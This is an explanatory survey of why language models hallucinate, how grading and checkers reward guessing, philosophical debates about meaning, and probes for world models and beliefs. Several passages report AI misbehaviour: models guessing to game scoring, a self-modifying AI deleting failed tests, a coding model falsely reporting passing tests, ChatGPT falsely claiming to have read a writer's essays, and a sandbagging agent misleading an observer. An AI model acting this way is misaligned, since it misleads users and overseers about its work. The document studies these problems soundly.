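As an example of the inequality, suppose that the text consists of true statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over the year. Each true statement about a birthday it has learned has a probability of 1/1,000. Each statement about the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The model therefore rejects all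 the errors, but it also rejects the 200 true statements about birthdays it hasn't learned. Those make up a fifth of the genuine text, which is half of the test, so its error rate in judging is 10%. It writes accepted statements exactly as often as they occur in the text, so δ is zero. By the inequality, at least 20% − 0.3% = 19.7% of what it writes is false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because it gives the right date in one of every 365 statements it writes about the other 200 people.

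The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" about the 200 people, but the training loss discourages it. On a true statement about one of them, a model that guesses evenly over 365 days has a loss of −log(1/365), or about 5.9 with natural logarithms. A model that abstains 99% of the time and guesses evenly otherwise has a loss of about 10.5.

Developers cannot easily count the facts that a model has never seen, but they can estimate how common such facts are. If they remove one statement from the training text, its fact is missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of statements that are the only mention of a fact is therefore a good estimate of how often the next statement will contain a new one, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In the birthday example, 1,600 randomly drawn statements would on average leave out about 200 of the 1,000 people, or a fifth.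 About 320 of the statements, also a fifth, would be the only mention of someone's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a model without further training to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem is weaker, because it subtracts an allowance for unlucky samples. With 1,600 statements the allowance is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing, but with 100 million it is about 1.5 percentage points and the guaranteed rate is about 18%, less δ. The theorem also assumes that the facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern. Models seldom misspell words, because spelling has patterns, and they seldom get a country's capital wrong, because texts repeat it so often. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and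 Kearns confirm the predicted link between novel facts and hallucination.

The proof uses no theory of truth, and it would work equally well if E contained misspelled sentences. *Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier version of the framework has no semantic notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The builders do need a concept of truth to decide which strings belong in E, because they have to know that "Mia's birthday is April 1" is valid if and only if Mia's birthday is April 1. That is just the T-schema, so a deflationary concept of truth is enough.

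### Grading that rewards guessing

The inequality applies to models that have learned only to imitate text. Developers can train them further to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program could use a table of answers and a calculator for the questions they cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations partly to how researchers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. The paper proposes subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model's chance of being right is p, answering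 earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when p is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if p is above | Average score at p = 0.3 | Average score at p = 0.8 | Average score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

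Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Ordinary grading slightly favored OpenAI's o4-mini, which got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, over GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the models scored higher with the safeguard than without it at every penalty.

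The experiment also bears on the isolated AI. An instruction to answer only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be *correct* covers thousands of questions at once, and no remark about a single question could replace it. To follow it, a model has to apply the general notion of truth that Yudkowsky described to its own answers. The four models partly managed this, abstaining more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. These models are no longer the strongest, and the test provides little evidence about current ones.

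It is less clear how much effect better grading would have by itself. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but affect which models and training methods developers choose. A model's confidence can also be calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it assigns 75% confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a less extreme case, a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. To reduce that rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its valid answers, which users may not accept.

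Models have some information about which of their answers are wrong. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), researchers averaged the log-probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its answer. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They then trained models to say "I'm not sure" when the average was low, without using information about which answers were right. A signal that correlates with truth may be enough for a model to abstain, but the researchers still needed a separate judge of correctness to find out whether the method worked. To study whether networks also represent truth internally, researchers use probes, which read the networks' activations.

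### Training against a checker

Developers can bring truth into training more directly when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model has to fix a software bug. It writes eight versions, and a program runs each against a set of *unit tests*, which call parts of the code with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. If only one version passes, it scores 1 and the others score 0. A common method subtracts the average score, here 0.125, from each, leaving 0.875 for the version that passed and −0.125 for each of the others. The training program then makes the first more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

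The same procedure applies to formal proofs, with a proof checker in place of the unit tests. The checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how often people have written similar ones, so this kind of training can take a model beyond imitating the text it learned from.

In both cases the truth signal comes from outside the generator. A unit test might encode the claim that a sorting routine returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2, and it passes exactly when the routine does so. This is again the T-schema, which the programmer has built into the test for one claim. The model can benefit from the test without a concept of truth, just as the isolated AI could notice that it was night without one.

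But an output can pass a check and still be wrong, or not be what people wanted. Suppose that a model writes a function to identify leap years, and the tests try 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, although it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. A proof checker is much stricter, since an accepted proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement may not be the one people had in mind. Someone formalizing the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, might carelessly write "p is prime or p + 2 is prime" instead of "and". The checker would then accept a proof that doesn't settle the conjecture, because the mistaken statement follows easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes.

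Checks on ordinary factual answers are weaker. A program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer because its wording isn't in the answer key, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. If the grader is a language model, it may accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently. A pass-or-fail reward also has the same problem as benchmarks, because it gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Chris Hay, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, thinks reinforcement learning teaches models to guess for this reason. Developers can change the reward, but they first have to decide for themselves how bad an error is compared with no answer, because no checker can determine that.

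There is no easy way to check many of the claims that people care about. HalluHard, a benchmark with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, distinguishes citing a source that doesn't exist from citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. On research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of invented sources from 38.6% to 7%, as The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, leaving them about four times as common as invented sources. A program can look up whether a source exists, but judging whether it supports a claim requires understanding both.

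A self-modifying AI most needs to check that its successor will form accurate beliefs in situations neither of them has met. It can run many tests on the successor beforehand, but it can't test it in those situations. If it can also rewrite the tests, it can get a perfect pass rate by deleting every test the successor fails. Engineers who maintain today's checkers know that deleting failed tests doesn't improve the code, and an AI that maintained its own checker would have to know this too.

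## Whether systems trained on text need meaning, or acquire it

To grade a model's answers as true or false, people have to assume that the answers mean something. "Mia's birthday is April 1" can be false only if it is about Mia. But a language model handles text as numbered tokens, and some philosophers and linguists argue that a system trained this way never produces meaningful sentences. Others think that its sentences mean what they would mean in a newspaper, or even that the system understands them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

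A sentence can have a meaning even if whatever produced it understands nothing. Passengers can rely on an automatic railway sign that displays "Platform 4" because engineers arranged for it to display the right number. Nobody arranges a language model's sentences in this way. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, conclude that the designers' intentions cannot give these sentences meaning, so any meaning they have must come from somewhere else.

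### The Chinese Room, symbol grounding and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with rule books for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the characters by shape and passes back the ones the rules specify. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he could run this one without understanding a word of Chinese.

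One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument puts the room inside the head of a robot, whose cameras and limbs could connect the characters for "apple" with apples. Searle answered that the camera signals would just give him more symbols to look up. Both versions of his argument are of little use to an engineer, because he stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so no test of them could reveal the lack of understanding.

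Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about. Harnad compared a system without it to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. He proposed tying a few basic symbols to the ability to recognize things by sight or touch. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description.

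Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem against the theory that people think by manipulating symbols in an inner language. Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that the problem arises only for such theories, or for theories on which a word gets its meaning by being paired with a thing. He thinks that words get their meaning from shared norms about how to use them, and that there is no good reason to attribute an inner language to a language model.

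Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, applied the worry to language models in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. A doesn't notice at first. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller claimed that the octopus would fail here because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

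The octopus thought experiment improves on the Chinese Room in one respect, because it makes a prediction. Bender and Koller tried the plea for help on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped anyone facing a bear. Today's chatbots give sensible advice. Gubelmann explains why this should not be surprising. If the octopus also listened to two other islanders, C and D, who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else, it could use this extra text to pass their advice on to A without ever seeing a stick. Sahlgren and Carlsson had already pointed out that most people would be no help against a bear either, though nobody doubts that they understand the word "stick".

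People also learn most of what they know about bears from others. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, add that the texts models learn from draw on centuries of observation and experiment, so readers can learn about the world from them without having observed it. A defender of Bender and Koller could still object that the octopus does not understand what it is saying, however good its advice. This is Searle's objection again, and no message from the octopus could settle it.

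### Where the meaning could come from

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Bender and Koller's assumption that meaning requires a link between words and things. They hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its *conceptual role*, which is how it relates to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and people understand these concepts by knowing how they relate to others. A network could learn such relations from text. To find out whether it has, Piantadosi and Hill would examine how its internal states relate to each other, because its training data and loss function are not enough to tell.

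The word "and" is a good case for the view that a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. Its role is to let a thinker go from two sentences to their conjunction, and from the conjunction back to each sentence. Perhaps anything that uses a word by these rules means "and" by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that an AND gate, an electronic component, has the same structure. Its output voltage is high only if both input voltages are high, and this might represent a conjunction or just the state of an electrical panel. The structure also doesn't determine which logical word the gate would represent. If an engineer reads high voltage as "false" and low voltage as "true", the same component computes "or".

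A richer set of relations rules out many such readings, but Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example suggests that some will remain. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets associate the same ideas with "water" and draw the same conclusions from it. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so conceptual role may be part of meaning, but it does not determine what "water" refers to.

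*Externalists* conclude that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of a word. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In their example, a student called Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though all he believes about Peano fits Gödel better, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not refer to anybody, because the ants have no such link to Peano.

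A model trained on the sentence that Luke read gets the name from the same source. A language model's inputs are strings of symbols with a history, and that history may be enough for reference even if the model has no access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing, but they do not claim to have proved that its words refer. They end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is persuasive against the demand for sensory contact. But Izzy is a person who presumably means to talk about whoever other people call Peano, and a language model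 may have no such intention.

According to Gubelmann, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the grounding problem is real for language models, but that reinforcement learning can solve it by causally connecting models to the world through people. For example, a rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia prefers the answer that names it, so that fact helps shape the network. More tentatively, they suggest that a model may also acquire grounding from a task in its prompt, such as matching color words to numerical color codes.

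This proposal explains why it matters what training rewards, but raters reward things other than truth. Stone and Stojnić describe research in which raters often preferred a convincing answer that supported their mistakes to one that corrected them. Training therefore connects the network both with Canberra and with what raters like to hear, so the problem with the mole detector and the rulers remains.

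### The dispute over speakers' intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist view of Luke's message but deny that a language model's words mean anything. In their view, words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and language models have none.

To support the claim about speakers, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although her words have a true reading that her listeners would naturally choose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that whether she has said something true depends on which kind of bat she had in mind. Her intention need not be a conscious plan, as long as her concept of the animal explains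 why she used the word.

One argument that language models lack intentions is that the tokenizer gives "bat" the same number, and so the same vector (a list of numbers that the network calculates with), whether the text is about caves or cricket. Nothing in the model would then correspond to having one kind of bat in mind. But this is true only of the network's first step. Stone and Stojnić explain that later layers combine each token's vector with information from the tokens around it, and that training pushes the vectors for different senses of a word apart because they help to predict different neighbors. They cite evidence that models do distinguish fine-grained senses this way. The shared initial vector therefore doesn't show that models lack intentions, though they may.

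Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which does not depend on tokenization. Suppose a community used the same sentences as English speakers, in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with the same connection strengths as one trained on English, so the strengths alone cannot determine what its words mean. An externalist can agree and add that the words' histories determine their meanings, as they do for two speakers on Earth and Twin Earth who think alike. The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to work out what a network's words refer to by examining only the network.

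They also have to explain how people learn things from meaningless text. They answer that readers interpret the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call the meaning readers give it *ersatz meaning*. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly and gets the reply that a bat can. The reader will take "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and false, and may well gain knowledge this way.

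Cappelen and Dever, who invented Alfred, take nearly the opposite position. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires as well as meaningful words. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then infer what else must be true of it from the connections between mental states. Something that understands and answers questions probably has beliefs, and something with beliefs and aims can act on them.

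Critics often object that a chatbot is just predicting text. Cappelen and Dever reply that a van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil, but that doesn't make it *just* pigments in oil. To justify the word "just", critics would have to show that text prediction leaves no room for understanding, which is the point at issue. This reply answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that the chatbot understands anything. Cappelen and Dever's positive case depends on how far people can trust their initial observations of chatbots. One reason for doubt is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It used simple pattern matching to turn users' remarks into questions, yet he reported that users felt as though they were talking to a sympathetic person.

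Stone and Stojnić think that both camps have accepted a mistaken theory of human language. They set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots produce meaningful language.
2. Language is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbots produce meaningful language, and Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić instead reject the claim that meaningful language requires intentions, for people as well as machines. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but slips and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant did not intend to use the word "rats", yet the sentence is about rats and is false. On their account, which word a speaker has used depends on which item the speaker's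 language system selected and where that item came from. The conventions of the language then determine what the word means. A language model also selects items that it acquired from earlier uses of the words, so its words have their ordinary meanings too.

Stone and Stojnić's account can also explain Sita's remark, since she selected the word for the animal, not the identically spelled word for the sports equipment. The slip of the tongue is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain, because the speaker's thought was about cats. Stone and Stojnić's account therefore seems stronger here, although it requires the items a network selects to resemble the words in a person's memory.

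Their view is not flattering to chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays and assured her that it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved them, and it quoted lines she had never written. A critic who calls that assurance false has to take the words at their usual meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the ersatz meaning was false, and Guinzburg would have had the same reason to stop using ChatGPT.

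### What networks learn from sequences alone

Philosophers have mostly argued about these questions from imaginary cases. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should settle them by studying the networks' representations. Experiments can show whether learning to continue a sequence leads a network to represent whatever produced the sequence, though they cannot easily show whether the network's words refer to anything.

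Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves, each a token that didn't indicate where the square was or that there was a board. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It could not have done this by memorizing games, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, retrained the network and tested it on those games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

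They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a network with random connection strengths. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predictions of legal moves then fit the altered board with an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes worked if they were trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black.

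Charles Jin and Martin Rinard ran a related experiment on computer programs, first reported in 2023. The programs steer a robot around a small grid with commands such as "move" and "turn left". Jin and Rinard trained a network to predict the next token in texts that gave examples of the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The texts never included the robot's position or direction while the program was running. As training went on, a probe could read these intermediate states from the network's activations increasingly well. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs that the network wrote were correct.

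The probe may have learned to work out where the robot would go from activations that recorded only the commands. To check, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, so that "turn left", for example, might turn the robot right. They calculated where the robot would then have gone and trained a new probe to find those states in the same activations. If the activations had recorded only the commands, the new probe should have done about as well as the old one. It did worse, which suggests that the network had represented what the commands originally did.

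Both experiments count heavily against the idea that training on form can produce only knowledge of form. But in both cases the sequence determines everything the probes looked for. In Othello, a list of moves fixes the position whether or not there are physical discs. The results would encourage a conceptual-role theorist, but an externalist would still want to know where the tokens came from.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for something deeper in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on about 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planets' positions, and it predicted later positions very accurately. Newton's theory explains such orbits by a force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

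F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions. The program should have recovered Newton's law if the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, but it found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not include distance. General language models of the time also failed a version of the test, although they could all state Newton's law.

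A network can continue an ellipse from a few earlier positions without calculating a force, much as Kepler described the orbits before Newton explained them, and its training required nothing more. Theorems that link an agent's success at many different goals to a world model do not apply to a network that only extends orbits. The result also doesn't show that a larger network trained on more varied data would fail to calculate the force.

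In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello. When they trained a network further to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board on which the right moves were legal. This is compatible with the 1.7% error rate that Li and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues used probes to show that information about the board is present in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. They found that it tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves.

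The difference can affect performance. In an earlier study, Vafa and other colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. One network gave valid routes nearly every time, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that do not exist.

### Does any design decision depend on a theory of meaning?

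For theories of meaning, Yudkowsky's challenge to BobTheBob becomes the question of which design decision would change if one of them were right.

Bender and Koller's argument seems to recommend adding cameras or a robot body to a text model. Developers have good reasons to do this anyway, since a model has to process images to describe an X-ray. They can test whether adding images improves the model's answers to text questions. If it doesn't, the remaining objection is Searle's, and he did not think that cameras would help. Gubelmann suggests asking whether a problem would disappear if theorists stopped thinking about it as they do. A robot that cannot find a stick would still be unable to find it. He worries that developers could waste a great deal of money trying to solve problems that would disappear.

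Mollo and Millière's theory gives developers a reason to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they already use it because it makes models more helpful. Cappelen and Dever write in their introduction that "different approaches to their design and use would be warranted" if AI systems lacked desires and intentions, but do not say there what those approaches would be. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion changes nothing in practice, since users can still learn from ersatz meanings.

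Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention a case that resembles a practical problem. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source of the name "Muhammad" in a model's training text, then on one externalist theory the name might refer to him even when the model is giving another Muhammad his credit score. A bank has to make sure that the score belongs to the right customer, but it would do this by attaching an account number to the request, which it would need on any theory of what the name refers to.

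Stone and Stojnić consider how designers might change chatbots if words like "them" referred to something only when the speaker intended it, and chatbots had no such intentions. Designers might then stop chatbots from using these words. When ChatGPT explained to Guinzburg why it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram, it wrote "because I never saw them". Under the new rule it would have written "because I never saw specific references like Madonna or Instagram", which is longer and just as misleading about what ChatGPT had done. Stone and Stojnić suspect that advice drawn from traditional theories of intention and communication will rarely be more useful than this.

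The experiments on sequences are more useful to developers. In the taxi study, networks trained on random routes formed more accurate maps than networks trained on efficient ones, which gives developers who want accurate maps a reason to train on random routes. But they can do so without deciding whether the network's street names refer to streets.

None of these works identifies a design decision that depends on which theory of meaning is right. Such a decision is most likely to arise in a self-modifying AI, because there the theories can disagree about part of the system itself. Suppose that an AI running a chemical plant has an internal variable for pressure, and its successor inherits the variable but gradually adjusts it until it follows temperature, which predicts the alarms better. A theory based on history may imply that the variable still stands for pressure, while one based on conceptual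 role may imply that it now stands for temperature. The AI could learn what it needs to know by raising the pressure at constant temperature and checking whether the variable changes. It would need a theory of meaning only if it had to rely on the variable in conditions it could not test, and nobody has yet shown which theory would work best there.

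## Whether a trained system has beliefs, and how to find them

Even if everybody agrees on what "the valve is shut" means, the chemical plant's operator still has to decide how far to rely on an AI that displays it. The AI may display the sentence because it believes the valve is shut, or only because that sentence usually comes next in a log. It may also believe the valve is open, and display the sentence because reassuring logs earned high scores in training. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs some idea of what it would mean for the AI to believe something.

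### Three accounts of belief

On a *representational* account, an AI believes that the valve is shut if it has an internal state that stands for the valve being shut and plays the right part in its reasoning, so the evidence for the belief is inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on such states and argue that language models meet all of them. Two of the conditions are that the state carries information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and that it helps cause what the system does. The Othello network meets both, since researchers could read the board from its activations and change its moves by altering them. The other three are that the system reasons with its states in familiar ways, that their structure mirrors that of what they represent, and that a selective process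 such as training produced them.

On a *dispositional* account, to believe that the valve is shut is to be disposed, in a wide range of situations, to act and speak as if it were. How the system works inside doesn't matter. The operator would check whether the AI refuses to start the pump behind the valve, predicts a rise in pressure and gives the same answer when she rephrases the question. If the AI refuses to start the pump but schedules a delivery through the closed pipe, its dispositions are mixed. It then believes in some respects that the valve is shut and in others not, and there may be nothing more to find out.

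The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended an *interpretive* account of belief. An observer works out what a system ought to believe, given what it has access to, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. People play against chess computers this way, by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do. For Dennett, a system really has the beliefs if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. McCarthy took a similar view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he credited a thermostat with beliefs such as that the room is too cold. He admitted that nobody needs such beliefs to understand a thermostat, because it has a simple physical explanation. He thought ascribing beliefs becomes useful when people know too little about a machine's internal state to predict its behavior in any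 other way.

The accounts agree about most people but not about machines. For example, McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs if believing requires reasoning. The interpretive account also has trouble with the operator's worst case. One observer might assume the AI wants to inform the operator, and another that it wants her approval. They will attribute different beliefs to it, yet both may predict every sentence it has displayed so far.

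Goldstein and Levinstein point out that nearly every theory of belief combines internal representations with dispositions to act. They think language models clearly have the representations, but are less sure that the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. The models' behavior in games suggests that the outputs might be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not find this evidence decisive.

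### What the world-model theorem proves

A system's behavior can sometimes reveal a lot about what it has learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals has a world model, and that an observer can recover it from the agent's choices alone. A world model in their proof is a set of estimates of the probability that taking a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using the term for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators.

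They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Goals consist of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then immediately turn on the dishwasher", and they may offer alternatives. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that the observer's estimate P̂ of each probability then satisfies

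|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for finding P̂. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door, and the true probability is 0.7. The observer gives the robot the goal of trying the door ten times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these alternatives. If r is 6, the door will open more than six times with a probability of 0.65, so a perfect robot chooses that alternative. If r is 7, the door will open at most seven times with a probability of 0.62, so the robot switches. An observer who knows nothing about the door but sees the robot switch at seven can work out that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More tries narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model.

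The agent need not be very good if the goals are deep enough. For the door, the error is at most 0.065 with a perfect agent at depth 101, and the same bound holds at depth 1,001 for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the whole state.

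The agent has to be good at goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that is perfect at one-step goals but need not be good at longer ones. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The theorem counts against Brooks's hope that machines could become generally intelligent without a model of the world, but it is compatible with the engineering-first view. If success at many goals guarantees a world model, builders can train for success and get the model without needing a theory of it.

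A world model in this sense may also fall well short of belief. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. An enormous table could list the best action for every goal and history. The procedure would recover 0.7 from that table, although no entry is about how often the door opens. On a dispositional account, an agent that acts from the table might still have a belief about the door, but on most representational accounts it would not.

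The procedure also recovers how the door really behaves, because it relies on the robot succeeding in the real world. But the operator is at least as interested in an AI's false beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, accurate or not. The observer must then assume that the agent has a model and acts sensibly on it, which is close to what Dennett's interpreter assumes. This assumption fails for an agent that is hiding its abilities, since it might deliberately switch at the wrong number.

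### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Engineers came to need a notion of belief when they wanted to know whether models were lying. If a coding model reports that its program passes every test when it doesn't, the same false report could come from a mistake or a lie. If the model is mistaken, giving it the test results should help. If it already has the results and is misreporting them, more information won't help, and the developers should look at what their training rewarded.

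One way to identify lies is to compare a model's answers at different times. In Liars' Bench, a dataset described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This definition requires no theory of belief, but it cannot identify a lie the model tells every time. Researchers have therefore also looked for beliefs in the network's activations.

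The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. It takes the list of numbers h that makes up an activation, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and training on labeled statements has produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. An activation of (1.5, 1) gives a total of 2, so the probe assigns the statement an 88% probability of being true. An activation of (0.5, 2) gives a total of −1, so the probability is 27%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

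The labels have to come from people, so the probe may learn to detect what people think is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They gave a model each statement along with its negation, and used the fact that the probabilities of the two should sum to one. If the probe gives the statement a probability of p⁺ and its negation p⁻, the loss is

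L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

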